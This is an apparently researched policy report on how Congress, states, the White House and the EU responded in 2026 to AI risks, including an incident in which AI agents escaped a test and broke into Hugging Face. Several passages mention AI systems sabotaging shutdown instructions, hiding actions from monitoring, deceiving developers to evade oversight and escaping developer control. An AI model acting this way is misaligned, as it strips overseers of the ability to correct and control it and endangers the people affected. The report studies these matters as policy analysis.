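On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year.

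Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the "kill switch" would be an order from the Department of Homeland Security to an AI company, and that the order would have to be proportionate to the danger. A company might first have to restrict some users or reduce the system's computing power. The department could issue an order if an AI sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring systems, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

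Although Lieu cited the break-in, his bill might not have applied to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to third parties. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

This mismatch suggests that Lieu had much of the bill ready before July, since two days is very little time to draft detailed thresholds and find a Republican partner. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that several safety groups, including ControlAI, were already backing the bill when it was introduced. The break-in probably gave Lieu a better moment to present it.

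The dates are clearer for the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Jay Obernolte of California introduced on the same day. It grew out of a 269-page draft they had released on 4 June, before the break-in. Obernolte, a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, had doubted the case for strict rules in 2024, so his position had begun to shift before the agents escaped.

He and Trahan also had a reason that had little to do with accidents, which was that states had begun to pass their own safety laws and a federal law would give companies a single set of rules. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed it, their draft would have overridden some state laws on how companies build AI models. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at a research institute that favours compulsory audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)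 that the states' safety laws were putting pressure on Congress to act.

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies that train the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that a new official in the Commerce Department could license the reviewers. The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

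The easier parts of the June draft moved faster. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in September.

The break-in seems to have changed what lawmakers understood as well as what they proposed. At a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" that autumn, the witnesses included Kokotajlo and the president of METR. An observer whose account Mowshowitz reproduces said that most of the senators knew the details of the incident and could discuss recursive self-improvement. One asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal. Another said that China's rulers would never let such systems run wild, so the two countries weren't really in a race. The observer was delighted by the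 hearing and may have been generous, but these remarks are very different from Blumenthal's 2023 remarks about jobs.

### Thune's talks and the Republican split

The Senate's main negotiations involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican and Commerce Committee chair; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 14 September, the day Trump called the danger a hoax, Thune said of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*).

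Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a proposal under discussion that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Federal courts might have a role if the government wanted to block a model's release. The same part of the proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Reuters couldn't find out what would count as "reasonable", and companies and regulators could easily spend years arguing over it.

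The talks were well advanced before the public alarm peaked. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. His resignation therefore can't have started the negotiations, though it may have made their outcome matter more. A day after that report, the senators already disagreed about how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar had both confirmed that the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

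Republicans therefore disagreed about more than whether to fear extinction. Trump and Sacks opposed new rules, while Mike Johnson said that legislation couldn't be rushed. Thune wanted protection against the worst dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and thought Congress could provide it "without in any way harming" America's lead. Hawley was more impatient. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, was working with Sanders, one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, on containing AI's greatest dangers.

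The table shows the latest reported status of each main proposal. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted it passed before January. |
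| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat), Obernolte (Republican) | Trahan was rewriting it in November, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risk | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Stalled in September. In November Cruz hoped for common ground in the next Congress. |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Announced in September. Sanders was still pressing for it in December. |
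| Stop Rogue AI Act, on tracking and controlling AI agents | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Announced on 9 September but not formally introduced a week later. |

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats will need four Republicans. If every member votes, overriding a Trump veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

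The cross-party pairs therefore matter even after a Democratic victory, though the victory may strain some of them. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Obernolte's original bill would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The new version may gain more Democratic support but lose the support of the Republican who helped write the original.

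Democrats don't agree among themselves either. Hickenlooper wants a select committee to bring the Senate's work on AI together, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own powers. In the House, members of both parties created an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and three chairs, including Moran. The caucus plans to investigate incidents quickly and tell Congress what caused them, but it can't pass a bill or compel a company to answer.

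### What polls say and how people vote

Politicians who take up the warnings can cite a lot of public support. In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research group NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". A Politico poll found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Mowshowitz quotes similar results that David Shor, a Democratic pollster, published soon after Coxon's resignation. His poll found that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival", and 80 per cent thought the same of widespread job losses within five to ten years.

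These poll questions don't measure how many people expect extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent might call it moderate and also think it somewhat likely that AI "could pose" a threat. The pollsters also raised the idea themselves, and a person who never thinks about AI can still answer sincerely when asked.

Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, and AI came 22nd, about level with crime. By then, its importance had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

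Political pressure depends on how many people would change their vote over an issue. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, and 64,000 of them think AI may threaten humanity's survival. If one in a hundred of those would vote against a representative who ignored the danger, she risks losing 640 votes. If 65,000 voters oppose a local data centre and one in ten of them would vote against her over it, she risks losing 6,500. The two opinions are almost equally common, but she faces about ten times as much pressure over the data centre.

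In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters said that data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other accounts, including Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), say that the combined 56 per cent referred to "AI and data centers". If the question joined the two, the poll can't show how many voters had AI itself in mind. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue.

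People's reasons for opposing data centres have little to do with extinction. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed building a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Another 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. That last group may include people who fear a catastrophe, but the one respondent quoted from it asked for better regulation and proof of safety.

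Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for people's fear of being replaced by AI and their worries about energy prices. He campaigns for AI safety, so this interpretation helps his cause, but even he didn't say voters were thinking about human extinction.

Congress has responded more quickly to concern about data centres, which matters to more voters, than to concern about catastrophic risk. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that also aims to protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Senators had other reasons to support the bill, so voters' anger about data centres may not explain the whole margin. Thune and Klobuchar's talks on catastrophic risk had produced no bill by then.

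Politicians also think about what voters may want at the next election. At a fundraiser in September, Barack Obama urged Democrats to build a framework for a public conversation about AI before the 2028 presidential primaries. Hickenlooper told his party's leaders that they had a "two-year audition" to show they could deliver on issues including AI safety. In December, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt the development of the most advanced models. It followed the example of the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Campaigns like this try to get people who agree with them in polls to call their representatives.

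### Interested, but in other dangers

Some advocates complain that lawmakers who engage with AI still don't address the risk that worries advocates most. News of a model's hacking abilities can get an advocate a meeting with a minister, but the discussion often covers only hacking. Officials may then return to deepfakes or child safety, and suspect that the other warnings are company hype.

The American record partly supports the complaint. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. AP quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework. Trump would be more likely to sign a bill on those subjects, but such a bill could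 leave out loss of control. Even the enthusiastic observer at the Senate hearing thought senators took self-improving AI seriously without necessarily talking about extinction.

Lawmakers who don't fear extinction may still vote for rules that would help prevent it. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose priority is catastrophic risk, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. An audit that finds a model hiding its actions is useful whether lawmakers voted for it because they were worried about bank fraud or about extinction.

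But the danger a lawmaker has in mind affects what a bill covers. A lawmaker worried about hackers and faulty products will naturally write rules for systems on sale. Advocates also fear that a model could escape control inside the company developing it, before any customer has used it. The AI Kill Switch Act as introduced might not cover such a model. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act comes closer to addressing their concern, because it would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build its successors.

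## Which AI harms reach the law

By December 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI, but California had. Objections to the advocates and their proposals help explain this, and they have affected policy in four main ways. Legislators revise a defeated bill to satisfy its opponents. Governments rename the institutes that test AI and change the institutes' work. Officials include some harms in their plans and leave out others. People who lose in one institution take their case to another. Lobbying, elections and accidents also affected the outcomes, and it's often impossible to tell how much each mattered.

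### How California's safety bill came back

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's bills on catastrophic risk. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later.

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write a safety protocol before training, take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and hire an auditor every year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have needed to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The state attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

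SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish information. Each must write its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and follow it. A developer that significantly changes its plan has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
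| Harms covered | Mass-casualty weapons, and cyberattacks or autonomous crimes causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, a safety protocol and the ability to shut models down | A published safety plan, risk summaries and incident reports |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
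| Supporters | Bengio, Hinton, Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | Encode, the Secure AI Project, labour groups and Anthropic |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, LeCun and Nancy Pelosi | Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress |
| Main objection | It would hold back innovation, and it judged models by size and not by use | It might burden innovative companies |

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for legislators, lists cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of models they use only internally, and instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency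 office.

The revision did much less to address Newsom's own main objection, that the bill covered only the largest models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security". But SB 53 uses the same computing-power threshold, and its revenue test exempts even more companies from the main duties. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) itself states that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that another law may then be necessary. Newsom's objection about size therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

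Newsom had also asked for rules based on evidence, and SB 53 met this request better than SB 1047 had. After the veto he set up a working group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li and two colleagues said the law moved towards their principle of "trust but verify". Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, gave the report and the lack of national standards as reasons for signing.

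Weaker opposition from the industry probably made signing easier too. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the first bill as "target No. 1 for Silicon Valley lobbyists", while the second had Anthropic's support. But Newsom doesn't mention lobbying in either message, so its effect on him is an inference. A coalition of more than 20 technology and youth safety groups also wrote to him in support. They argued that children might be safer today if social media had started with similar guardrails. This argument linked a law about catastrophes to a more familiar worry.

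The concessions made SB 53 much weaker. A fine of $1 million is 0.002 per cent of $50 billion in annual sales. It's also unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Lawyers could argue about both conditions.

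The law still gave advocates something they had wanted for years, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers must also report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally. The legislature noted that the leading companies had already published safety plans voluntarily. Companies could ignore those plans before the law, but now they must follow them or change them publicly.

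### From "safety" to "security" and "super intelligence"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Excluding bias made the change a bigger loss for AI ethics researchers than for advocates who feared catastrophe, who lost only the word "safety" from the institute's name.

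The British institute doesn't seem to have weakened. The Week's *AI*, a round-up of press commentary from May 2026, quotes the columnist Parmy Olson, who called the institute "the best-funded AI vetting agency in the world" and said it was the only government agency that Anthropic had trusted with its Mythos model.

The American institute has had a harder time. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept testing models before release and publishing results, but more important changes came in 2026.

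- In April the White House made a former Anthropic researcher resign days after he became director. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
- In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI.
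- After Trump's order of 29 September on terminology, CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
- In October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official told it that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.
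- On 8 November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

It is hard to blame the name changes for CAISI's halt in publishing, which came about a year after the first change and about three months before the second. The reported cause is a struggle inside the administration over who should control testing, which became more urgent when Mythos showed how well a model could hack. The Verge, as quoted by The Week, said that Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus". It also attributed the White House's move towards more oversight to new rules in other countries and Sacks's departure as AI adviser.

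Trump's officials therefore took one of the dangers advocates warn about seriously, though Trump dismissed the larger warning. Governments already have agencies for hacking and biological weapons, so officials can treat these as ordinary security problems. But security agencies are used to keeping their findings secret, and the companies' rivals, outside researchers and voters can learn less from unpublished tests. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

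AP's account of the informal reporting comes from two anonymous former officials. The earlier report about the three transfers makes it more believable, though outsiders can't easily confirm an informal arrangement. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs both, because it has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If the centre published its methods and results again, outsiders could judge whether the new arrangement had affected them.

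Trump said in his order that the latest name for artificial intelligence, "Super Intelligence", better captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order applies the term to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence but doesn't change the wording of any statute, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

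The new usage could make the advocates harder to understand. When Sanders says he wants to ban superintelligence, he means a system that doesn't exist yet. Someone accustomed to the government's vocabulary might think he wants to ban chatbots.

### Children in, discrimination out

The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress on 20 March 2026 has seven areas, including child protection and the preemption of state laws. Smith (2026) points out in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that it omits algorithmic bias, transparency, environmental effects and the privacy of anyone but children. Loss of control isn't one of the seven areas either, so the omission of bias is poor evidence that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

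There is a documented reason in the case of bias. In December 2025 Sacks, one of the framework's main architects, called state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" "ideological meddling" and said that AI models should strive for the truth. An earlier executive order had required federal agencies to buy only AI systems that put accuracy and objectivity first, and linked companies' safety and moderation policies to a "leftist woke agenda".

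Sacks's best example is Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of a Black George Washington. Smith agrees that this was a bad way to deal with bias, but describes another case where correcting bias made the software more accurate. American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the sickest people, but it predicted whose treatment would cost the most. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as less needy than white patients who were equally ill.

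Suppose two people have the same illness, but the health system will spend $10,000 on the first and $6,000 on the second because the second has more trouble getting appointments. An algorithm that selects everyone with predicted costs above $8,000 will help only the first. If it predicted illness instead, it would treat them alike. Smith reports that correcting the real algorithm would have nearly tripled the share of Black patients who got additional support. Sacks has a good objection to models instructed to misrepresent history, but it doesn't work against correcting a model that measures the wrong thing.

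A defender of the White House's framework can say that discrimination is already illegal, whether or not a company uses AI. In the framework, the White House says that states shouldn't burden the use of AI for anything "that would be lawful if performed without AI". *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* (Saubestre, 2026) responds with the example of a landlord who screens thousands of tenants with software trained on data from decades of discrimination. Each rejection looks like an ordinary decision, and no applicant can see the pattern. A rejected applicant can sue under existing law, but she first needs a reason to suspect the software, which audits or disclosure rules could give her.

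Saubestre thinks the framework's section on children is its most developed. It covers sexual exploitation, abusive deepfakes and unauthorised copies of people's voices and likenesses. She says these harms are "visible, discrete, and politically legible", which plausibly explains why policymakers have addressed them. A parent can tell a legislator what happened to her child, while someone rejected by hiring software may never know why. Congress had already addressed one of these harms in the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

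Saubestre objects that even this part of the framework relies heavily on parents and barely addresses children's own rights to privacy and information. The White House also wants to open federal datasets to companies that train AI, and she says it doesn't explain how this fits with its promises on children's data.

A Republican bill in Utah shows that adding child protection to a safety bill isn't enough to get it passed. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who used to work at Google, wrote a bill like SB 53 that would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

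The letter probably helped stop the bill, though we can't tell how the Senate would have voted otherwise. Fiefia suffered little for defying his party's president. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

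### Congress, the states and the White House

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to stop them through Congress. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order.

His order told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme. A president can use an order to direct government lawyers or, within limits, to set conditions on grants, but he can't repeal a state law. That usually takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

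The administration then tried other ways to preempt state AI laws. In its March framework, it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would let federal regulation override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has opposed each of these moves. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC told the commission it had no authority to preempt state law.

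Lawsuits can lead to a change in a law even if no court agrees with them. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in employment, housing, credit and health care. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

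The lawsuits are a plausible cause of Colorado's retreat, but not the only one. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, legislators had already delayed it once, and businesses had complained about the cost of complying. Sacks still got the result he wanted, since his clearest complaint had been about laws against algorithmic discrimination.

Other states went ahead with AI laws. Connecticut passed a broad one in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked the governor to veto it. By CCIA's count, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), 1,134 state AI bills were introduced in 2025 and 131 were enacted, or about one in nine. The count includes every kind of AI bill, so it doesn't show how often states regulated catastrophic risk.

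Companies have a reasonable case for a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave the example of state laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. Small firms may find it hardest to keep up with differences between states. But CCIA's claim that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much less convincing. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

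State lawmakers reply that waiting for Congress leaves people unprotected. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on some state AI laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud. Many safety advocates would find that division risky unless Congress had already passed a strong law, because it would otherwise remove rules like SB 53 without replacing them.

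The November elections strengthened the states' side. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues, who think the states may move faster than Congress. Several of the winners had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance, so any new laws may have little to do with catastrophe.

Trump's remaining alternative to legislation was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the companies agreed to three kinds of check:

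- internal teams to monitor what their most capable models can do and whether they behave as intended
- independent assessments by outsiders
- independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure that the company fixes any faults.

The accord mentions cyber, biological and chemical threats. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* adds that companies promised to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. Neither report mentions discrimination as a danger.

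The accord includes the outside audits that California's legislators gave up in SB 53, but it is only "morally binding", whereas SB 53 has penalties. AP reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. A company could hire a friendly auditor, or stop hiring one, without breaking any law.

The timing suggests that the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation helped bring about the accord. AP says Trump made a series of policy changes after the resignation, and the November elections were five weeks away. Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to assure the public and customers that the technology would work as intended. Trump may also have hoped to weaken demand for a law, but that motive isn't documented. His new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, had 120 days from early October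 to recommend the government's next steps.

### The European Union and the five harms

The European Union's AI Act covers both discrimination and catastrophic risk. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. The original proposal concentrated on uses of AI that could hurt people now, such as software for hiring, lending and policing. Developers of these "high-risk" systems would have to check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which normally means those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

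The European additions left the rules on high-risk systems in place, which suggests that a law can cover both kinds of harm. The penalties are also much larger than California's. A model developer can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum under SB 53.

The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Industry had also lobbied for a delay. The same law banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images from 2 December 2026, so in Europe too, protection for children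 moved ahead of protection against discrimination.

Job loss has led to the least legislation, although Shor's September poll found that more voters expected widespread job losses than thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. In its framework, the White House proposed more AI training in apprenticeships and education, and research into how jobs are changing. Employers would strongly oppose a rule against replacing workers with AI, and economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate. Either could explain the lack of legislation, but there is no public record of legislators saying which one does.

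The table shows where each harm stood in December 2026. The rules are American unless marked otherwise.

| Harm | Who pressed it | Main response | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Safety advocates, Anthropic and security officials | Officials accepted it as a security problem, but many companies objected to strict duties | California requires safety plans and incident reports, and New York has passed a similar law. There is no federal statute. The EU regulates the most capable models. |
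| Loss of control | Safety advocates and some AI company staff | Trump called it a hoax, and others said that slowing down would help China | SB 53 covers it but doesn't require a way to shut models down. The White House Accord is voluntary. EU developers must assess systemic risks. |
| Harm to children | Parents, youth safety groups and politicians in both parties | Broad support, with disputes about parental control and privacy | Federal law bans publishing intimate deepfakes of children and adults. The main preemption proposals would spare many state child safety laws. The EU bans AI-generated abuse material. |
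| Discrimination | AI ethics researchers and civil rights groups | Sacks called state laws "ideological meddling", and businesses objected to the cost | Ordinary civil rights law applies. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software. Colorado weakened its law, and the EU postponed its main duties. |
| Job loss | Unions, voters and some politicians | Vance and others promised higher productivity, and the White House proposed training | No federal law limits the replacement of workers by AI. |
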